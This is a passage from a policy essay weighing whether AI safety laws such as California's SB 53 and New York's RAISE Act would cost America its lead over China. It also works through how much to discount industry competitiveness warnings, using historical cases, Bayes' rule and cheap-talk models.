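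Approval can take much longer. Abiri, who thinks regulation rarely slows innovation, cites American drug approval as an encouraging example because the median review fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. But a ten-month review could last longer than the whole American lead in AI. If a company needed a licence only to release a model, it could keep training the next one during the review. A pause in training would stop that work, so a six-month pause by American companies alone would shorten the lead by up to six months. Most campaigners who want a pause want China to join it.

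The disclosure laws could also expand. New York's regulator can write further rules under the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A company may reasonably worry about that, but it should object to the kill switch and estimate its cost, rather than attribute that cost to a law that requires only a report.

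### Chinese companies have rules too

China has regulated AI services for longer than California has. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes Chinese rules that have grown in stages since 2022 and include government filing, assessment and technical standards. She complains that Americans treat China as the difficult last country to join a system that others must build first.

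Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what the services produce. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must also file details of its algorithm and pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. Since September 2025, services have had to label their output, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

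The government enforces these rules. The internet regulator says it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. Abiri reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months during a security assessment, a much longer delay than SB 53 is likely to cause. The process later became more routine, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services.

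Beijing has also relaxed its rules to help its companies compete. The 2023 draft would have required every service to get a licence, but the final version dropped this requirement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. So each government can point to the other's leniency as a reason for its own.

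The Chinese rules, however, are mainly about content such as political criticism, pornography and fraud. They apply to services for the public in China, so a company can train a model and use it internally, or offer it only abroad, without going through the process. SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Chinese standards bodies have published guidance on weapons and on losing control of AI, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but both are voluntary. Chinese companies do have rules to follow, then, and a more accurate claim would be that they face no binding rules on the most extreme risks, at least in China.

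#### Western rules that bind Chinese models

The American state laws and the EU's AI Act work largely as product rules. DWT notes that the RAISE Act applies to developers who make their models available in New York, and the AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market. A Chinese company that sells there has the same duties as OpenAI.

In practice, many Chinese models fall below the American threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ calculations as of May 2026, two from Elon Musk's xAI and one from OpenAI. The list must be incomplete, because companies seldom disclose this number and Chip Dispatch expects Anthropic to have to register too. But a threshold based on computing favours Chinese companies, because they have fewer chips and have learned to manage with less computing.

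Legislators can change that without repealing anything. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some cheaper models made by distillation, though legislators later removed that provision. CSIS thinks they had added it because of DeepSeek. A Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. The EU can already apply its strictest rules to a smaller model if it judges the model dangerous enough.

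Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Anyone can download and run one, and under the RAISE Act a company that only hosts someone else's model isn't a developer. If a New York business runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the only company with duties under the law may be in Hangzhou, where New York has little power. OpenAI was right about this problem in 2025. A legislature could ask American hosting companies to offer only models whose developers have published the required documents, though that wouldn't stop a business from downloading others.

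### Where an AI company could go

In May 2023 Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced a Dublin office that September, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the Act, so Altman's remark about leaving was probably part of a negotiation.

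Altman was talking about leaving a market, not moving production. A company that stops selling in Europe loses its European customers and gains nothing elsewhere. Some companies have partly done this. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European users, citing unpredictable regulation. This left Europeans with fewer models to choose from, but it didn't require Meta to move any of its developers, some of whom worked in Paris.

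Moving to escape an American state law would achieve even less. A company that leaves San Francisco for Texas or Abu Dhabi still has to comply with New York's RAISE Act if it offers its models there. A process rule, such as a limit on how fast they may train new models, would give companies more reason to leave.

Even then, several things would make it hard for developers to move. A frontier developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and the US government controls where they can go. It also needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city. In its 2025 submission to the White House, which Abiri quotes, Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but the reason it gave was a shortage of energy. Staff can move more easily, and researchers often change employers, but they'd have to want to live in the new place, and the best-paid jobs are mostly in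 California. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British tech founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but that is weak evidence that they would do it.

Once a trained model's weights are public, anyone can copy it to another country in minutes. This is more like a bank recording its trades in London than a battery recycler building a furnace in Mexico. American customers can switch to a Chinese model even if no American developer moves abroad.

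In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The article attributes this to the models being cheap, easy to customise and effective. A safety law that adds 1% or 2% to the cost of training can explain very little of the switch. Airbnb also gains from a cheaper model even if OpenAI loses a sale, so the loss to the country is smaller than the loss to its AI companies. The chairs were more concerned about security, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

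### How long a lead lasts

In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares two sites rather than two countries, but it is consistent with Alexander's estimate of a tenfold American advantage. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

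American models' lead over Chinese ones has shrunk despite this large advantage in computing. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI vanish too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. On a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He attributes this to falling training costs, published research, staff who change jobs and the growing number of open-weight models.

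These figures exaggerate how far China had caught up. When two models both get close to full marks on a test, the gap between them shrinks even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also stop in early 2025, and a difference in scores doesn't show how many months behind China was. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, which supports Abiri's main point.

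If leads vanish quickly, an American company that loses a few weeks to a safety rule can also catch up quickly, which weakens the claim that the loss would last. But if quick copying brings a dangerous ability to China or the open internet within months whatever American companies do, a rule that binds only those companies gives limited protection, much as the American ban on CFCs in spray cans did.

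Abiri concedes that a year's lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive advantage, such as a breakthrough in defence. His case therefore depends partly on what a country could do with that lead.

#### Nineteen days in June

The US government provided a small test of what a delay does. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version reserved for selected customers. Three days later, according to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July.

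No Chinese company took the lead while they were gone or in the months that followed. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, first in its index, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google.

The test is weak because customers who lost Fable could turn to OpenAI or Google, so other American companies gained most of what Anthropic lost. The order also didn't require Anthropic to stop training new models, and 19 days is too short to show what six months would do to the whole industry. But the test does count against the idea that delaying one company's release by a few weeks would hand America's lead to China.

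The government's behaviour suggests that it doesn't believe this either. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. An administration that accepts a possible 30-day wait for national security can't easily argue that SB 53 would make the US lose the AI race to China.

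### Ways to keep the rule

Lawmakers could reduce the disadvantage without dropping the safety rule. Congress could replace the state laws with one federal standard. The RAISE Act already lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if New York's regulator accepts it. Legislators could also extend the rules to cheaper models, as Michigan's bill would, or keep Chinese models out of sensitive uses. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

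Decisions about chips would probably matter most. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to about two. Alexander estimates that safety laws reduce a tenfold lead to 9.8, so people who oppose SB 53 because of China but support selling it advanced chips are worried about the smaller loss.

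An agreement with China is the most complete remedy but also the least certain. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. China is promoting itself as a leader in AI safety, and in July the heads of state of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand attended its main AI conference in Shanghai, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). If China wants credit for responsible AI, it may find it harder to refuse every limit on its own companies.

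### Why AI might be different

Carmakers and chemical companies warned about lost sales, but AI could also affect which country would win a war. Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. A country that has such a model three months before its rival can repair its own systems and, if it chooses, break into its rival's. The best answer to Abiri is that even a short lead could have lasting effects, because the rival can't undo what happened before it caught up.

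AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. No earlier industry's product has helped to improve itself like this.

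The faster AI progresses, the more each month of a lead matters. If, as a simplification, models' ability doubles every six months, a company three months ahead has a model about 1.4 times as able as its rival's. If ability doubles every three months, the same lead makes its model twice as able, and if it doubles every month, eight times as able. A company far enough ahead might also use its better models to extend its lead in months.

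METR's finding is solid evidence that one company progressed faster on one kind of task, but it doesn't show that a lead sustains itself. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Chinese companies can also use AI to speed up their research, including American models and copies of them. SB 53 was in force for most of the time Anthropic was speeding up. The law may have burdened the company, but it didn't stop the company's progress from roughly doubling in speed.

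#### The same facts make safety rules more valuable

If AI improves twice as fast, people have half as long to notice a problem before the next model arrives. A model that can find thousands of flaws in other people's software does far more damage than a less capable one if it escapes control or someone steals it. A stolen model could also harm people anywhere, unlike a gas leak at a PVC plant, which harmed the people who worked there.

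Theft also matters to the race itself, since a company that loses its weights to Chinese spies can lose its whole lead at once. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased models, and Alexander suggests that safety rules might for this reason help the United States stay ahead. Suppose the lead is 180 days and a rule costs six of them. If theft would wipe out the lead, the rule pays for itself once it lowers the chance of theft by more than about three percentage points:

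6 ÷ 180 ≈ 3.3%

A law that only requires a company to describe its security might not lower the chance by that much. Setting a minimum security standard probably could, and it would still cause far less delay than a pause.

This reply is much weaker as a defence of a long pause by the United States alone. If AI speeds up its own development, a Chinese company that kept working through a year-long American pause could overtake its American rivals and be hard to catch. Someone who expects this acceleration has good reason to fear both a careless race and a one-sided pause, but very little reason to fear a law that causes a delay of only a few days.

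## How far to discount the claim

Checking the links takes time and usually leaves some doubt, so a listener still has to decide how much a company's own word should count. A discount is the amount by which a listener lowers the probability or the size of a predicted harm because of who predicts it. Past warnings give a rough idea of how large it should be:

| Prediction | What happened | Strategic? | Where the claim held or failed |
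|---|---|---|---|
| US vinyl chloride limit, 1974: the industry will be liquidated | False, though some old plants struggled or closed | Partly | Cost was about a quarter of the forecast |
| US car rules, 1971: buyers will switch to imports | Imports grew, mostly for other reasons | Yes | Rivals did not escape the rules |
| US limits on CFCs alone, 1978–87: European producers will gain | Partly true | Partly | Rivals escaped, but a treaty was a remedy |
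| REACH, 2002–03: Germany will lose up to 2.35 million jobs | False for the softer law that passed | Probably | Cost was far too small for such losses |
| EU carbon market, since 2005: factories will leave | Little sign of it at low carbon prices, unknown at high ones | Partly | Business mostly stayed |
| US lead limit, 2009: battery recycling will move to Mexico | True | Not known | Business moved, but the national loss was small |
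| US tax on foreign securities, 1963: bond business will go to London | True | Probably not | Business moved, but American banks kept much of the profit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2006: New York will lose foreign listings | Partly true, for small companies | Partly | Cost was high, but large companies stayed |
| US derivatives rules, 1998–2000: trading will go offshore | Unknown, because Congress exempted the trades | Probably not | Officials overlooked the risk of keeping the business |
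| Kyoto Protocol, 1997: American jobs will go to exempt countries | Unknown, because the US stayed out | Yes, for oil and coal companies | Rivals escaped, but cost was low in Europe and Japan |
| Canadian cigarette taxes, around 1990: smuggling will grow | True, with the manufacturers' help | Yes | Remedies existed |
| Plain cigarette packs, 2011–12: smuggling will grow | Probably false | Yes | Other causes explain the growth |
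| Australian cigarette taxes: smuggling will grow | Largely true | Partly | Smugglers took the business, but enforcement was weak |

The battery recyclers are on the list because production moved, whether or not anyone in the industry predicted it.

Four of the 13 predictions came true or largely did, two were partly true, four look false, and nobody can yet judge the other three. But in no case did all five links in the argument clearly hold, usually because the nation lost little or a remedy was available. The base rate (the share of similar past claims that came true) could therefore be as high as 40%, or four of the ten predictions that can be judged, if a listener counts only the prediction about business, and as low as zero if they count the whole argument against the rule.

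### Why the list is not a fair sample

Many of these cases are famous because campaigners chose them to make a point. Economists have favourites too. Eight of the 25 rules that Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson checked in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) used market incentives such as fees or tradable permits. Very few rules work this way, but economists like them and so may study them more. The forecasts for seven of the eight were too high. (The paper's detailed results count only two of the 25 forecasts of total cost as too low. The six in its abstract matches the count for the cost of each unit of pollution removed.)

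Governments also change rules before adopting them. Harrington and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which an industry predicts ruin, the government delays the rule and perhaps softens it, and engineers find cheaper ways to comply in the meantime. The final cost is low, and people cite the case as another false alarm, although the original forecast might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once. Harrington and colleagues also cite a study of 12 rules, which found that officials had made cost-saving changes to all of them.

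Simpson (2011) points out in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that the record also leaves out rules that governments never issued. This omission makes industry look less reliable than it is if legislators dropped the most harmful rules, but it could make industry look more reliable than it is if legislators mostly gave in to whoever lobbied hardest.

Even a cost measured after a rule takes effect depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. Forecasts for the 1990 American limits on sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of cuts that would have happened anyway, largely because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to ship. Good data are also scarce. Simpson searched studies covering scores of rules and found only 18 with usable figures for total cost both before and after. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas,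 Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major environmental rules and found that most dealt with how companies had complied, while only some gave information about parts of the cost.

### How much a warning should change the estimate

Suppose a listener guesses that 15% of competitiveness claims like this one are true. How much should the listener raise that estimate when an industry makes the claim?

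How far to discount the claim depends on how often the industry would make it if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18.

Odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of hearing it if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose the industry makes the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false:

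0.176 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%

To do the same calculation with whole numbers, suppose that 300 of 2,000 proposed rules would make the country lose its lead. The industry complains about 285 of those 300 rules and 1,360 of the other 1,700. That makes 285 of its 1,645 complaints justified, or 17%.

The listener has learned almost nothing from the complaint. It raised the estimate slightly, so it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A warning from an industry that complained about only 10% of harmless rules would raise the estimate from 15% to about 63%.

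An admission against interest changes the estimate much more. Suppose one large company breaks ranks with its trade association and says that it can live with the rule. If companies in its position would say this 5% of the time when the threat is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the probability falls from 15% to about 2%:

0.176 × (0.05 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.022

The listener should check whether the statement really goes against the company's interest. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company hoped to sell the substitutes.

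*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, by the psychologists Young and de‐Wit (2025), sets out a version of this calculation for political claims and tests it in two experiments. In the model, a completely biased source's statements depend only on which side it favours, so they carry no information about the facts. People who have sincerely persuaded themselves of their claims also count as biased. Warnings from an honest lobbyist and a cynical one therefore deserve the same discount if each would have given the same warning whatever the facts were.

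### Cheap talk and checkable evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which one person knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who decides what to do. The paper shows that messages can be more informative when the two people want more similar things. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly give only a range, not an exact figure.

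Suppose a rule will cost a company between nothing and $100 million, and the regulator thinks every figure in that range is equally likely. The company wants the regulator to believe the cost is $10 million higher than it is. The regulator can't take an exact figure at face value, because the company would add $10 million to the true cost.

*Lecture 4* from an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024) gives a formula for how much the company can still credibly reveal, which here is only whether the cost is below or above $30 million. The regulator will then assume the middle of the range, $15 million or $65 million. A company with a cost of exactly $30 million would like the regulator to believe $40 million, which is halfway between those two figures, so it gains nothing by lying. A company with a lower cost prefers the regulator to assume $15 million, and one with a higher cost prefers $65 million. If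 the company wanted to exaggerate by $25 million or more, nothing it said about the cost would be credible.

Wolitzky notes that talk is uninformative if the sender always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Many lobbyists are in that position, and a trade association that opposes every rule comes close to it.

Asking such an association to compare two rules can still be worthwhile. In an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, which Wolitzky presents, a seller has two products and earns the same from either. Buyers have no reason to believe general praise, but they can believe the seller about which product is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. A legislator can likewise ask a company which of two rules would hurt it more, as long as the company doesn't think one of them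 is much more likely to pass.

What a company tells regulators can range from cheap talk to evidence it can withhold but can't fake, such as audited accounts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the cases in between. Testimony under oath and statements to investors fall in this middle range because lying can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out checkable facts if the person deciding knows the subject and understands what each party wants. Such an official can treat missing information as a bad sign. If a company says a law will delay its next model by six months but won't show its schedule, the official can assume the schedule would not help the company's case.

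Hearing from competing parties is not generally enough for a listener who knows little, but it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Legislators who hear from both Nvidia and Anthropic about chip exports will probably learn more than legislators who hear from five companies that all want the same law dropped.

### Discounting the size

A company can be right that a rule will cost it business and wrong about how much, so the size of the loss needs a separate discount. Suppose an industry predicts 10,000 lost jobs. A listener who thinks the loss is 17% likely, and that the industry doubles its figures, should expect an average loss of 850 jobs:

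0.17 × 5,000 = 850

Simpson reports that a 1997 study by Hart Hodges found that 11 of 12 industry cost forecasts were more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues complain that Hodges sometimes compared an early forecast with a later forecast rather than with actual spending. An older study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry overestimated the investment needed for four of five rules from the 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency for three. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

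Forecasters often miss simple changes in behaviour. When American officials considered a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle, they expected it to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit became official, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows.

Even so, halving every forecast could be a mistake. Simpson notes that most forecasts can be too high even when forecasters are right on average. Suppose an agency predicts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine cost $80 million and one costs $280 million. The agency overestimated nine times out of ten, yet the total is exactly the $1 billion it predicted. His test of the 18 usable official forecasts found no clear bias in either direction, but the forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much. That supports giving official forecasts a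 wide margin of error but no automatic cut. Industry forecasts probably need both, though in rare cases a rule costs far more than anyone expected, as Sarbanes-Oxley did.

### From a probability to a decision

A listener who puts the chance of losing the lead at 17% may be tempted to ignore it. That would be a mistake if the loss would be large. A rule is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its direct cost plus the expected competitive loss:

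cut in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > direct cost + chance of competitive loss × size of that loss

Take another made-up example, in any unit of money. The competitive loss would be 100, the direct cost of the rule is 2, and the disaster it guards against would cost 5,000. If the competitive loss is 17% likely, the right-hand side is 2 + 17 = 19, so the rule must cut the chance of disaster by about 0.4 percentage points:

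19 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.4%

If the competitive loss is 80% likely, the right-hand side is 82, and the rule must cut the chance of disaster by about 1.6 percentage points to be worth having. So an unlikely loss can still make up most of a rule's expected cost, and a rule can be worth having even if the company is probably right about the loss.

The calculation also shows how precise the estimate needs to be. If the rule cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it prevents an expected harm of 50 and breaks even when the competitive loss is 48% likely. A legislator then only has to decide whether the likelihood is above or below 48%, and doesn't need to settle whether it is 10% or 20%.

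The cut in the chance of disaster has to allow for leakage, which could leave it close to zero.

### Two claims about AI

AI companies and their allies say that regulation will let China win, but what this claim means depends on the rule. It can mean that a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 would make America lose its lead, or that a one-year pause in training by American companies alone would.

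The companies would probably make both claims whether or not they were true, so their word deserves the same heavy discount in each case. But the starting probabilities should be very different, since a disclosure law probably costs a company days and the pause would cost a year, which is longer than the American lead. The figures below are illustrative and use the same likelihoods as before, 95% and 80%:

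| | Disclosure law | One-year American pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a competitive loss before companies speak | 3% | 60% |
| Chance after they warn of it | 3.5% | 64% |
| Size of the loss | 10 | 100 |
| Direct cost of the rule | 2 | 30 |
| Cut in the chance of disaster needed to break even | 0.05 points | 1.9 points |

The company's warning barely changes either probability. A listener can dismiss the first claim and worry about the second while trusting the companies equally in both cases.

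Neither result settles what to do. The required cut of 0.05 points is small, at one chance in 2,000, but a law that mostly makes companies publish what they already do might not achieve it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, and thinks a pause would reduce it by a tenth, would expect a cut of two points and could favour the pause. But that person would also have to consider Chinese companies, which could eliminate the cut by pressing ahead carelessly during the year.

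In 2025 Sam Altman accepted some federal rules but opposed requiring government approval before release. His objection to approval is weak evidence by itself, because he could make it whether or not it was true. The distinction he drew between the two kinds of rule is more useful, because a company that simply wanted less regulation could have objected equally to every rule. It suggests that a legislator should worry more about the competitive effects of delaying a release than about those of lighter rules.

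### Objections to discounting

AI's military uses and its role in its own development may make it too unusual for a base rate taken from chemicals or cigarettes to apply. That is a good reason to doubt any particular starting estimate, but not to take companies at their word. With the same likelihoods as before, their warning raises an estimate of 5% to about 6% and one of 50% to about 54%, so even a listener who has no idea where to start learns very little from it.

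Choosing a separate comparison for each link in the argument also helps. Other disclosure laws are a reasonable guide to what a disclosure law costs, even if nothing resembles AI as a whole. The link from a short lead to lasting power is the one without good precedents, so estimates of it should be much less certain.

Safety campaigners' forecasts need the same treatment. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, found a slight tendency in official forecasts to overestimate both the costs and the benefits of rules. Sometimes the two errors have the same cause. American steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule about coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply, so workers also got less protection than expected. For car exhaust inspections, the Environmental Protection Agency slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and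 greatly overestimated the reduction in pollution.

People who want a government project often exaggerate its merits. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials grossly overestimated ridership and underestimated the cost. A group that campaigns for AI safety would probably warn of disaster whether or not one was likely, so its warning is weak evidence too. The July 2026 letter on pacing should be discounted less, because the AI company employees who signed it made a request that came closer to going against their own interests.

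The break-even figure lets a reader apply both discounts at once. Suppose campaigners say that a rule would cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, and a listener halves that to 0.5 points. In the earlier example, the rule is still worth having if the competitive loss is 17% likely, because it then needs to cut the risk by only 0.4 points, but it isn't worth having if the loss is 80% likely.

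Philosophers raise a different objection, that judging a claim by its source is a fallacy. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls the circumstantial ad hominem, is dismissing a view because it suits the person who holds it. Its example is a factory owner's study showing that pollution is within legal limits. People may reject the study as self-serving even though it is sound.

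When a company cites a study, a listener should check the measurements, and if they are right it doesn't matter who paid for them. But often the only evidence is the company's word, and then it makes sense to ask whether the company would have made the same claim even if it were false. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a growing body of research that treats facts about the speaker as evidence in this way.

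It is a fallacy to go further and treat a lobbyist's warning as a sign that the danger isn't real. In the first example, the warning raised the probability from 15% to 17%. Anyone who lowers it below 15% after hearing the warning is assuming that lobbyists are less likely to warn of a danger when it is real than when it isn't.
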